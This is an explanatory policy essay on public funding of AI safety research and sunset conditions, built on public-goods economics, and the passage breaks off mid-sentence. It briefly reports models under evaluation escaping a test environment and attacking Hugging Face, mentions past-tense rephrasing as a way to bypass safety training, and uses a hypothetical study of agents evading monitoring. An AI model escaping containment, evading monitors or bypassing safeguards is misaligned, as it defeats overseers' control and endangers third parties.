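# Public funding of independent AI safety research and information, and when it should end

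## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

AI safety knowledge consists of the research results, test methods, evaluations and incident records that help people predict, prevent or limit harm from AI systems. AI companies produce part of it. Universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes produce the rest, with money from taxpayers, philanthropies and sometimes the companies. Outsiders can learn much less than they need. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, found that tests made before a model's release often fail to predict how it behaves afterwards, and that developers withhold much of what they know about training data, internal test results and safety problems.

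One proposal for filling these gaps makes three claims:

1. Markets produce too little AI safety knowledge.
2. The public should therefore pay for independent research and for public information, meaning findings that anyone may read and use.
3. The payment should lapse once private provision is sustainable.

"Sustainable" means that private payers supply the same knowledge, at adequate quality, openly and independently, and look likely to continue without public money. A large private budget is not enough, so a developer that tripled its safety team and published nothing would not meet the standard.

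The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for public funding in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, which it published after an AI security incident in the summer of 2026. The group calls the science of making AI reliable a "collective good" that companies have neither the incentive nor the ability to supply alone. It considers philanthropic money too limited to close the gap and asks Congress to fund this research.

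### Who produces the knowledge and who pays for it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ their own safety researchers, test their own models and decide what to release. Universities train researchers and do much of the more fundamental work. Non-profits outside the companies, such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do unaided, also test models. Government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute, employ technical staff to study advanced models. Public research agencies, such as the National Science Foundation in the United States, pay outside researchers. Philanthropic funders, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), support many of the non-profits.

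Businesses that buy AI systems, and insurers that might cover them, could one day pay for much more independent safety research and information. How much more is hard to guess, because demand depends partly on what developers choose to sell. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) expects that differences in companies' commercial strategies could lead customers to want either more safety or less.

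### The economic terms

Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the standard definitions. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it diminishes what others can use, as with a grain of rice. It is excludable if someone can keep others from using it, as a landowner can with a field. A streetlight is not excludable, because its buyer cannot keep others from using the light. A **public good** is neither rivalrous nor excludable. A **club good** is excludable but not rivalrous, like a film in a half-empty cinema. Some economists use "public good" more broadly. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* treats non-rivalry as the most important property and so calls a club good an "excludable public good".

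An item can move between these categories. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology made it possible to exclude listeners who had not paid. Similarly, a patent lets its holder exclude others from using an idea for a limited time.

An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision that causes it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets someone create non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms the victim but not the developer or the user. An example of a beneficial externality is a beekeeper's bees pollinating a neighbour's orchard. Every public good creates such benefits, but many externalities don't involve a public good.

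A **market failure** is a case in which voluntary exchange yields less total benefit than some feasible arrangement would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical example that can be applied to safety research. Suppose two firms would each gain 100 from a finding that costs 150 to produce. Together they would gain 200, so the finding is worth its cost.

| | Other firm contributes | Other firm does not |
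|---|---|---|
| **Firm contributes** | 25 each | Loses 50; the other gains 100 |
| **Firm does not** | Gains 100; the other loses 50 | 0 each |

Each firm does better by not paying, whatever the other firm does, so neither pays and the finding is never produced. Real people are less calculating, and in laboratory games with the same structure, total contributions typically reach 40% to 60% of the best possible amount. Market failure therefore means that people contribute too little, but not necessarily nothing.

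A **government failure** happens when a public remedy wastes resources or makes the outcome worse because of poor information, politics or capture (when an industry comes to steer the officials meant to serve the public). A mild example would be a grant programme that paid for research that companies were about to do anyway.

### Accepting underproduction and rejecting the rest

Markets may underproduce safety to varying degrees. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing businesses build on it. These could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. In Tsoy's model, competition generally drives these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, while the language model's provider may invest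 too little because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. The analysis covers spending to reduce ordinary errors in products. It leaves out catastrophic risks and the production of safety knowledge that others can use. Still, it is a reason to ask which safety work the market neglects before assuming that it neglects all of it.

Someone can accept the shortfall and still oppose public funding. *How Market Failure Arguments Lead to Misguided Policy*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to judging markets against an unattainable ideal. It argues that a market's actual results should instead be compared with those of a realistic, flawed government programme. That method seems right, but a realistic programme may still produce better results than a bad market.

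A legislature could also try to fund safety research by requiring AI companies to carry insurance. British shipowners in the eighteenth century often paid for lighthouses in a similar way, through dues at the ports. Nobody could charge a passing ship for the light, but a port could charge a ship that wanted to dock. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)*, a study of frontier AI, examines how insurance might pay for research. If the insurer is a mutual, which its policyholders own, a law that forces AI companies to join also forces them into a joint venture on safety research. The study treats this as a possible addition to public grants, which it still regards as essential. Someone more sceptical of public spending could adopt the insurance scheme without the grants.

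One can just as consistently support public payment and oppose the sunset. The simplest reason is that the underlying problem may never go away. If nobody can charge for a published finding now, it is unclear why anybody could in ten years. Another reason is that a funder who can stop paying has power over the people it pays. As a remedy, Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a freestanding research institution with an irrevocable endowment, which is close to the opposite of a sunset because the funder has no further say after handing over the money.

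The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion that a good may be public *because* the government provides it. If the state gives something away, no private seller has a reason to work out how to charge for it. If this applies to safety knowledge, free public provision could delay the private market whose arrival is supposed to end it. A supporter of sunsets might take that as an argument for a fixed end date. An opponent could reply that the programme was meant to make findings open, and that a finding behind a paywall is a poor replacement for one that everybody can read.

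### Four products, and what a seller could charge for

AI safety knowledge comes in at least four forms, and they differ a good deal in how easily anyone can sell them.

**Basic safety research** yields general findings about how AI systems work and how to control them. Researchers have found, for example, that filtering a model's training data can prevent it from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Any developer can use a published finding like this without paying. A company could keep the finding secret or patent a technique, but then fewer systems would benefit. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that computing power, funding and skilled researchers are rivalrous (one party's use leaves less for others) and excludable (others can be denied access), while the knowledge they produce often is not. A laboratory can therefore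 sell a researcher's time much more easily than a published result.

**Test methods** are procedures for finding out what a model can do or how it fails. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can bypass a model's safety training, so a set of rephrased requests, with rules for scoring the answers, would make a usable test. Its owner can keep the questions private and charge for each run, which makes the test a club good. Secrecy also has a technical advantage, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have not seen. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the test measures what its owner claims, and Bengio and colleagues count opaque testing practices among the field's weaknesses.

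**Evaluations of particular models** apply a method to a named system. One evaluation tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions about suicide. All three reliably refused high-risk requests for instructions and answered very low-risk factual questions, but they differed on the cases in between. A hospital choosing a chatbot might pay for that information, and so might a developer that wants to reassure the hospital. This is probably the easiest of the products to sell if the buyer gets a private report, since a published one gives patients and rival hospitals the same information for free.

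**Incident and evidence records** collect what has gone wrong and what researchers have learned. Any such record would include OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models it was evaluating had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Nobody can charge much for a fact that is already in the newspapers, but a firm could sell an organized database of such incidents, with analysis, to insurers or large customers. Subscribers' money would not, however, give the firm the power to make companies disclose incidents.

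Buyers' interests also leave gaps within each product. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, predicts that companies will repair failures that hurt their revenue, such as chatbots that give bad customer service. It describes companies as less likely to address the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact, where it is unclear who would be liable.

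### Three questions about independence

A useful test of whether research is independent is who pays for it, who chooses the question and who may publish. People often call research independent when the researcher works outside the company under study, but that definition is too loose, since an outside researcher may depend on the company in other ways.

A developer's internal safety team depends on the developer for all three. An outside firm that evaluates a model under contract may design its own tests but still need the developer's permission to release the results. Research counts as independent here only if the developer under study controls none of the three.

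Under public funding, the government pays for the research instead of the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* is one example. Governments set its broad question when world leaders asked for the evidence at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The UK's AI Security Institute provided part of the secretariat, and the Crown owns the text, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Anyone may reuse most of the text under an open licence.

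Other arrangements have fared worse. The Technology Policy Institute observes that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute within two years, that Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and that industry-funded bodies drift towards consensus. Each of these bodies had some independence but was still vulnerable to the institution that housed or funded it.

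A researcher with outside money, a free choice of question and a full right to publish can still learn little if the developer refuses access to the model. An unlimited right to publish is also not always desirable. Blomquist and colleagues note that better tools for understanding a model's inner workings might also help people build riskier applications. Someone may have to withhold certain details, and the developer under study is a poor choice for that job.

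### The forms that public money takes

Governments can support this work in several ways, which differ in how much control the government keeps over the question.

| Form | What the government provides | Who picks the question |
|---|---|---|
| In-house institute | Salaries, equipment and a legal mandate | Officials and the institute's director |
| Grant | Money before the work begins | The agency names a field; applicants propose projects |
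| Prize | Money after someone achieves a stated result | The agency names the goal; entrants choose the route |
| Tax credit | A lower tax bill for firms that do qualifying research | The firm |
| Compute access | Time on publicly funded computers | The researcher, within the rules of access |
| Matching fund | A public sum for each private sum | Mostly the private donor |

A tax credit suits this proposal poorly because the developer chooses the research question and controls publication. The credit may therefore increase safety research without funding any that is independent. Matching funds are biased towards topics that already attract donors.

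The Federation of American Scientists proposes a hybrid: a consortium in which the government pays for staff, AI companies contribute computing credits and access to their models, and universities supply researchers. The proposal also includes quick grants for early-stage ideas, as well as advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a technology once someone has made it work. A fellowship programme would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants that the fellows would hand out. Companies in the consortium would keep full commercial rights to the results, and the government would get unlimited rights for its own purposes. These terms alone do not give the public a right to read any of the results. A programme meant to provide public information as well as public funding has to require it in its contracts.

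### Three kinds of sunset

A sunset condition ends a programme unless someone renews it. The simplest kind is a fixed date, such as the five-year limit in one US bill. Everyone can see when the date arrives, but a legislature has to choose it years ahead, when it knows little about how private funding will develop.

A sunset by review instead sets a time at which somebody must decide whether to continue. The quality of that decision depends on the test the reviewers apply. The UK government's guidance on weighing up spending proposals, *The Green Book* (2026), is a reasonable starting point. Officials must explain why the government needs to act, set measurable, time-limited objectives, and compare every option with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if the proposal does not go ahead. They must also correct for the tendency of such forecasts to be too optimistic. For a renewal,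 business as usual is what would happen if the public money stopped. Reviewers cannot observe that outcome, and the people who know most about it often have salaries that depend on the decision.

A sunset by condition ends the funding when a stated event occurs, whatever the date. This version is the closest to the proposal's wording and the hardest to draft. If the condition counted only private spending, developers could meet it by buying confidential evaluations of their own models, with no gain in openness or independence. The four products would also reach any sensible threshold at different times, if at all. Hospitals and insurers might pay for model evaluations long before anyone volunteers to pay for basic research, so a single condition covering both would end support too early for the research or too late for the evaluations.

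## Why markets may produce too little AI safety knowledge

Private funders can take over from a public programme only if whatever stops them from paying today goes away. Economists have had a general explanation for why private funders don't pay since about 1960, and most arguments for publicly funded AI safety research apply it.

### Research that its producer cannot keep

Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that firms fund too little basic research. A firm compares the cost of research with the profit it expects to make from the results. Basic research often produces findings that the firm cannot patent and that become useful many years later, in fields where it does no business. Most of the value then goes to others, so the firm rejects projects that would have been worth their cost to society. Nelson expected firms with many product lines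 to fund more basic research than specialised ones, because they are more likely to have a use for a surprising result.

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) added the problem of risk. Research may fail, and a firm cannot easily insure against that because insurance gives researchers less reason to try hard. Arrow also noted that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth until they learn it, and by then they have no need to pay.

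Patents and secrecy help a firm recover its costs but limit who can use its findings, so Arrow saw a trade-off between producing knowledge and spreading it.

How well this argument fits AI safety depends on the type of research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues only that we should strongly suspect a shortfall in exploratory work, which has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others. The upfront costs are high for anyone outside the large companies. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the figure has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Outside researchers therefore cannot afford to check a developer's training decisions by repeating them.

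### The five-developer example

Paul Samuelson's *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) gives the rule for how much of a public good to produce. With an ordinary good such as bread, each person buys another loaf if it is worth the price to them. But everyone can use the same unit of a public good, so society should keep producing more as long as the next unit's total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost.

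Suppose five developers would each gain $4 million from a study of how AI agents evade monitoring. People outside the industry would gain $40 million, mostly because the study would help prevent harm. The total benefit would be $60 million.

| Cost of the study | One developer alone (gains $4 million) | All five together (gain $20 million) | Everyone (gains $60 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Refuses | Would pay | Worth funding |
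| $30 million | Refuses | Would refuse | Worth funding |

If the study cost $10 million, a consortium could charge each of the five developers $2 million and leave each $2 million better off. The consortium might still fail to form, because any three developers would gain $12 million between them, enough to make the study worthwhile without the other two. Each developer can therefore hope to be one of the two that stay out and pay nothing, and arguments over who pays may delay the study for a long time.

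If the study cost $30 million, even a perfectly run consortium would turn it down, because the developers' combined gain would be only $20 million. Outsiders would gain $40 million, but they are too numerous and scattered to join the consortium and help pay for the study.

The market has therefore failed in two places, which call for different remedies. The failure among developers is a problem of organisation that a trade body or a joint contract could solve, and a government might only need to bring the companies together. If the government paid for the whole $10 million study, it might crowd out money that the industry would otherwise have found.

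However well developers cooperate, a market failure remains between them and the public. To correct it, somebody has to pay on the public's behalf, or the law has to make developers bear more of the public's losses. Public money need not cover the full cost. If a project costs $30 million, slightly more than $10 million would be enough to persuade a working consortium of developers to fund the rest.

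The difference also affects when public funding should end. Developers could build a lasting consortium within a few years, and public support for studies like the $10 million one could then end. The shortfall on the $30 million study would last as long as most of the benefit went to people who weren't paying for it.

Samuelson's rule also implies that even if some safety research is underfunded, the next project may not be worth its cost. Suppose a second round of experiments would cost another $30 million and bring $2 million to each of the five developers and $15 million to outsiders. The combined gain would be $25 million, which is less than the cost, so nobody should fund it.

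In practice, nobody can observe the outsiders' $40 million, and Samuelson pointed out that people have a reason to understate how much they value a public good if their answer will determine their bill. The example also unrealistically assumes that all five developers gain equally. If one developer stood to gain $12 million, it would buy the $10 million study alone and the other four would benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group like this "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues apply the term to powerful states. It may also fit the largest AI companies. If so, the market would supply more shared knowledge than equal gains would suggest.

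### Harm to people who are not customers

Much of what outsiders gain from safety knowledge is avoided harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the car's buyer, but only the buyer can respond by choosing another make next time.

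The same paper gives an example of this problem from Microsoft, which had warned that others could use facial recognition to invade people's privacy or suppress political speech. A developer might prefer to build in safeguards, but without liability or regulation it may not recover their cost. Microsoft therefore called for rules requiring companies to invest in reducing the risks.

A developer has even less reason to pay for safety research when harm is slow to appear or hard to trace. Harm from an AI system may involve the company that trained the model, another that built an application on it, a business that deployed the application, and a user. A victim may be unable to show whose decision caused the harm, especially if the records are confidential. Bengio and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with AI.

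When the harm from an AI system would fall on strangers, its developer has less reason to take precautions and less reason to study the hazards. A finding about a hazard is worth little to the developer if it mostly prevents other people's losses. Learning about the hazard could even weaken the developer's legal position, because it could no longer claim ignorance.

### Buyers who cannot judge safety

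Customers willing to pay for safety may be unable to recognise it. George Akerlof described the consequences of this kind of problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of second-hand cars, where sellers know much more than buyers about which ones are bad.

Suppose a business would pay $100 extra for a safe AI system, and making the system safe costs the developer $60 per customer. If the business can tell which systems are safe, both sides gain from the sale. If it can't, and believes that half of the systems on offer are safe, it will pay only $50 extra for any of them. A developer that does the safety work then loses $10 on each customer, so it stops. As buyers learn that fewer systems are safe, they offer even less. Eventually no developer makes its systems safe, even though every buyer would have paid enough to cover the cost.

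Askell and colleagues expect AI customers to have roughly the same trouble judging safety as people who cannot directly evaluate aviation software, with the added difficulty that nobody can easily explain a neural network's decisions. They also note that a company may misjudge the safety of its own product, in which case it will invest too little in safety even if customers are willing to pay for it.

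In Akerlof's argument, buyers' ignorance leads to too little safety, but it also creates a business opportunity for a trusted evaluator. In the example, an evaluation that cost less than $40 per customer would make the sale worthwhile again, so the careful developer would have a reason to buy it. Private payers could therefore take over funding for evaluations of particular models.

Such a market would need evaluators with real access to the systems. In the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators needed more time and more direct access than they had, and that developers typically lacked strong incentives to grant either. Customers would also pay mainly to learn about risks to themselves. A hospital has more reason to pay for a test of whether a chatbot will mislead its patients than for a test of whether the same model helps someone build a weapon.

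### Racing to be first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI system in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works without a disaster. A disaster gives everyone a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing to a rival.

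Suppose two teams know each other's capability, one leads by 0.2, and their enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.6. Winning would give the follower an expected payoff of almost 0.6, while losing would give it half of 0.8, or 0.4. So the follower undercuts the leader, which then has to lower its own safety to stay ahead. This continues until the leader reaches 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and it has no reason to do so because losing already gives it an expected payoff of 0.2. The leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of only 0.1, the chance would be 80%.

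In the model, danger can also increase with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Less obviously, it increases when the teams know more about each other's capabilities. This complicates the case for funding public information, because a published evaluation that revealed a close race could make the race more dangerous. However, this result concerns information about who is ahead. The model does not cover published methods that make safety cheaper or faster, which would reduce what a team gives up by being careful.

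This argument depends on a large reward for being first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may not exist. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and see what regulators will allow, and some studies of other industries find that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. Askell and colleagues also think that AI companies may compete to stay ahead indefinitely, with no final winner, and say that their analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios.

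The industry's structure gives some reason for pessimism. A leading model is very expensive to train but cheap to serve to each additional user, which favours whoever captures the market early. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues compare AI developers to early commercial airlines, which had high fixed costs and thin margins and sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares low.

Current advocates rely heavily on the argument that AI companies are racing each other. Americans for Responsible Innovation attributes slow progress on safety to fierce competition and the difficulty of the research, and lists market pressure, geopolitical pressure and personal rivalries between executives among the causes. Competition can plausibly divert researchers and computing power from safety. Difficulty alone is a weaker argument, because companies pay for plenty of hard research, including the training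 of better models. Difficulty leads to underinvestment when a company also expects others to receive most of the benefit, which is Nelson's point.

### When competition raises safety spending

Tsoy's model of a language-model provider and its competing business customers gives a more mixed result. In the main version, accidents cost the businesses money through lost reputation or fines, while the provider faces neither liability nor reputational damage. The provider still cares about safety because it can charge more for a safer language model.

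Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training.
2. Each business negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each business decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The businesses decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The model expresses a business's cost per unit of output as

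cost = a + b ⁄ N^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, *N* is the effective amount of safety data and β (beta) measures how quickly the data helps. A business's own data counts in full towards its *N*, because it is relevant to that business. The provider's data is less relevant and counts for less, but it helps every business at once.

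Rivalry is why the businesses tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business that reduces its accident costs can take customers from the others, and it counts those customers as a gain even though the industry as a whole gains nothing from their switching. With five businesses and products that are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a business values a cost saving at about 3.7 times its value to the industry. If β is 1, the business ends up with nearly twice as much safety data as would maximise joint profit.

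Joint profit is a narrow standard for judging whether companies invest too much in safety, because it leaves out consumers. Tsoy also calculates the investment that would be best for consumers and companies together, counting what consumers gain from the product but not the direct harm that accidents do to them. By that standard, five companies selling close substitutes still overinvest, but they underinvest if their products are less alike, at 0.4 on the same scale.

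The provider pays for safety data that benefits all the businesses, but it bargains with each of them separately and keeps only part of the gain. Suppose the fee is a flat subscription, each negotiation splits the gain equally, and the usefulness of the provider's data grows with the square root of its quantity. Then, as long as the businesses are adding data of their own, the provider will supply about a quarter of the amount that would maximise joint profit. Together the businesses would pay for more, but no single negotiation includes the benefit to the others. This closely resembles the failure of the $10 million consortium, except that it occurs among a developer's customers. A subsidy to the provider might correct it, and Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies involved.

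When another business enters the market, the provider gains a customer for the same safety data and so has more reason to collect it. But the existing businesses earn less profit and so spend less on safety themselves. Adding competitors can therefore lower total investment when there are few of them and raise it when there are many.

Tsoy's results hold under the restrictive assumptions that the businesses are alike and that access to the language model doesn't let any of them drive the others out. In an extension with several providers, competition lowers their fees and leaves investment unchanged, as long as switching between them is costly.

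The model is good evidence against the claim that competition always leaves safety underfunded. But it omits knowledge that outsiders can use, so it does not weaken Nelson's argument about shared findings.

### What companies have their own reasons to fund

Companies pay for a good deal of safety work. Askell and colleagues start from the standard result that companies would invest the right amount in safety if markets worked well and everyone had perfect information about expected harm. Customers would then pay less for dangerous products or avoid them. Real markets don't meet these conditions, but companies still have these motives to invest in safety.

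**Reputation.** A developer whose system harms people may lose customers for years. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues suggest that concern for long-term reputation could create stronger incentives for safety than short-term competition implies. This incentive is strongest for failures that customers can see and trace to a particular company.

AI companies are already subject to contract law, criminal law and the law of negligence. Tsoy finds that if the government shifts part of the existing liability from businesses that use an AI model to the model's provider, total safety investment stays the same because the provider raises its fees. New liability encourages investment if more safety training can prevent most of the accidents, but it also reduces profits, which discourages investment.

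**Customer demand.** Business customers may insist on assurances before they give an AI system their data or let it act for them. Akerlof's argument implies that this demand motivates developers only to the extent that customers can get good evidence of safety.

Private money seems likely to favour safety research that also improves the product. For example, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This can make a chatbot both less toxic and more helpful, so companies have commercial reasons to pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues list several areas where safety research is hard to separate from improving capability, including reliability and methods for overseeing advanced systems. They consider work on incident response procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for auditors easier to separate.

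Founders and staff of AI companies may care about the consequences of their work as well as profit. Askell and colleagues describe the assumption that companies pursue only profit as a worst case, and do not find it plausible. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence that these measures work in the long term.

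These motives support the four products of AI safety knowledge unevenly. They work best for **evaluations of particular models**, because a developer wants to find a fault before its customers do. But a developer that pays for an evaluation to protect its reputation has the same reason to keep a bad result private.

Markets only partly supply methods for testing AI safety. Developers need good tests for their own use and may share them if one company's accident would damage trust in the whole industry. They have less reason to fund a test that mostly reveals harm to people who aren't customers, or one that makes their own model look worse than a rival's.

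A company has a motive to support basic research when the findings are likely to improve its products, or when it is large enough to use whatever the research finds. The four motives give companies little reason to support research that would help every developer equally or whose benefits are decades away.

Incident records may have the weakest private support. Every developer would benefit from reading about its rivals' accidents, but reporting its own may invite lawsuits and bad publicity. Each company therefore does best by reading the shared record without adding to it, and if they all do that, the record will be empty.

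### Safety as a global public good

A country, like a company, may receive only part of the benefit of the safety research it funds. Blomquist and colleagues argue that it may also underinvest in safety if it can benefit from other countries' spending. In the earlier example, suppose all five developers are in one country, whose other residents receive a quarter of the outsiders' $40 million gain. The country gains $30 million, just enough to cover the cost of the more expensive study. If those residents receive only a tenth, the country gains $24 million, and a government that counts only national benefits will refuse to fund it, although the world would gain $60 million.

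How serious this problem is depends on what it takes to provide the public good. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied a classification by the economist Scott Barrett. Some global public goods need only a "single best effort". For example, one capable country can deflect an asteroid and protect everyone, and it has good reason to do so for its own sake. Others, such as nuclear non-proliferation, require "mutual restraint" and are much harder to secure because each country is tempted to abandon restraint. Barrett gives knowledge as an example of a single-best-effort good, and AI Impacts puts the technical problems of AI safety in the same group. It puts restraint over who controls and benefits from very advanced AI in the mutual-restraint group.

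This is encouraging for national research programmes, since one large government might find safety research worth funding whatever the others did. However, AI Impacts was writing about a future in which governments lead AI development, and it expected a serious effort on the technical problems only if those governments were not racing. Blomquist and colleagues add a third type of good, which is only as strong as its "weakest link". They put basic safety capabilities and monitoring in this group because an unsafe system built in one country may harm people in all of them. Generous research funding from one government would not solve that problem.

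Blomquist and colleagues discuss objections to this framing at length. One is that it spreads responsibility too widely, which may make it easier for the few companies and governments that create most of the risk to avoid theirs. Poorer countries may also suspect that "global" safety rules will protect the position of rich ones, as some did in climate negotiations when emissions limits seemed likely to slow their industrialisation. A further criticism, from debates over COVID-19 vaccines, is that talk of market failure reduces the state's role to repairing markets and diverts attention from unequal access.

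The objection to sharing requirements that bears most directly on funding is that companies may choose to learn less about safety if they expect to have to share what they find. This is Arrow's trade-off between producing knowledge and spreading it. It is a reason to be careful about forcing companies to disclose research they have paid for, but a much weaker reason to oppose openness as a condition of public grants, because the taxpayer has already covered the cost.

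States face a similar trade-off when a safety finding also makes AI systems more capable. A government may keep such a finding secret to preserve an advantage over its rivals, even if sharing it would make everyone safer. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe ordinary capability improvements as safety advances. A public funder that paid for such work would be buying research that the market already supplies.

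### How much direct evidence there is

Most of this case rests on theory and on comparisons with other industries. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking". It also said that evidence was scarce on whether delayed and uncertain harms lead companies to underinvest in reducing risk.

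The corresponding chapter of the 2026 edition does not repeat either statement. In it, Bengio and colleagues say that companies may lack sufficient incentives to invest in research and other efforts to reduce harm, but they do not describe a direct study that fills the gap. The missing caveat is therefore not a good reason to think the evidence has improved.

The closest thing to direct evidence is Delaney and Guest's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which sorted the technical safety research published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into categories and considered the companies' incentives to work on each. Delaney and Guest found three categories that had few or no papers and where they did not expect those incentives to grow much. These included multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and "safety by design",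 which tries to build systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs about their behaviour.

This fits the theory quite well. The benefits of multi-agent safety would be spread across many companies, and safety by design is exploratory research of the kind Nelson expected firms to avoid. But the survey counted published papers, and a company may have good reasons not to publish its research, such as denying attackers the details of its defences. Delaney and Guest therefore also assessed companies' incentives, using their own judgement. Companies may also neglect a line of research because they think it will not work. If they are right, the lack of papers is not a market failure, and a public funder would waste money by filling the gap.

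## How public funding can fail to add safety

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that markets invest too little in invention. The best-known objection, made by Demsetz (1969) in *Information and Efficiency*, is that Arrow compared a real market with an ideal government. Most later objections to public research funding describe particular ways in which real governments fall short of that ideal.

### Comparing a real market with a real government

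According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz conceded that an ideal intervention might improve on the market but argued that Arrow had not shown that an actual one would. Demsetz called Arrow's method the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other.

He thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies. The "grass is greener" fallacy is to assume that the government will do well wherever the market does badly. The "free lunch" fallacy is to mistake an unavoidable cost for waste. For example, researchers make less effort when a public funder absorbs the losses from failed research, just as they would if an insurer did. The "people could be different" fallacy is to treat ordinary human behaviour, such as making less effort when insured, as a defect that a better policy would remove.

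Public funding looks less worthwhile once officials' mistakes and the harm done by taxes are counted. In the five-developer example, one study cost $30 million and was worth $60 million. If officials pick a useful study only half the time, and a useless one is worth nothing, a programme of such studies breaks even. If raising the $30 million also does $6 million of damage by discouraging work and investment, officials have to pick a useful study 60% of the time to break even.

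But the same method can favour the government. The developers would never have paid for that study, so officials who chose well 70% of the time would waste money on three studies in ten and still do better than the market. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) gives the same reading of the argument, in which a textbook market failure is a starting point for discussing real institutions and it doesn't follow that every policy will turn out badly.

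Opponents of public funding can also idealise private funding. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz himself of the nirvana approach in a 1967 paper on property rights, because the paper purported to compare institutions but analysed only one. Anyone who wants private payers to fund AI safety therefore has to say which payers, and what they would realistically buy.

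### When public money replaces private money

Philanthropists already pay for a good deal of independent safety research, and they may give less once the government pays too. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyzes how far this crowding out could go if donors care about the total supply of the public good and about what they have left for other purposes, but not about who paid.

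Suppose two donors each have $90 million to divide between AI safety research and everything else. Each wants to maximize its own spending on everything else multiplied by total spending on safety research from all sources. This product is largest when the two amounts are equal, so each donor gives $30 million to research and keeps $60 million for other purposes. Total research spending is then $60 million.

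| Public programme | Each donor gives | Government spends | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $0 | $60 million |
| Small, with the tax on the two donors | $20 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Small, with the tax on other people | $23.3 million | $20 million | $66.7 million |
| Large, with the tax on the two donors | $0 | $80 million | $80 million |

In the second row, the government taxes each donor $10 million and spends the money on research. Each donor responds by giving $10 million less, so it still has $60 million for other purposes, and total research spending is still $60 million.

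This result doesn't depend on the numbers or on multiplying two amounts together. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove a version for a wide range of preferences, provided that only donors pay the tax and they all keep giving. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, emphasise that it fails if anyone's tax exceeds what they would have given. In the last row of the table, each donor owes $40 million in tax but would have given only $30 million. Neither can cut their gift enough to offset the tax, so total research rises.

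Few taxpayers have ever given money to AI safety, so the third row is more realistic. The donors in that row are no poorer, but they give less because research is less scarce. The agency would report spending $20 million but would have added $6.7 million. With nine such donors instead of two, it would have added only $2 million.

How much a donor cuts back also depends on what else it could do with the money. MIT's lecture notes on public goods derive a formula for a single donor. For each extra dollar of public spending, the donor cuts its gift by

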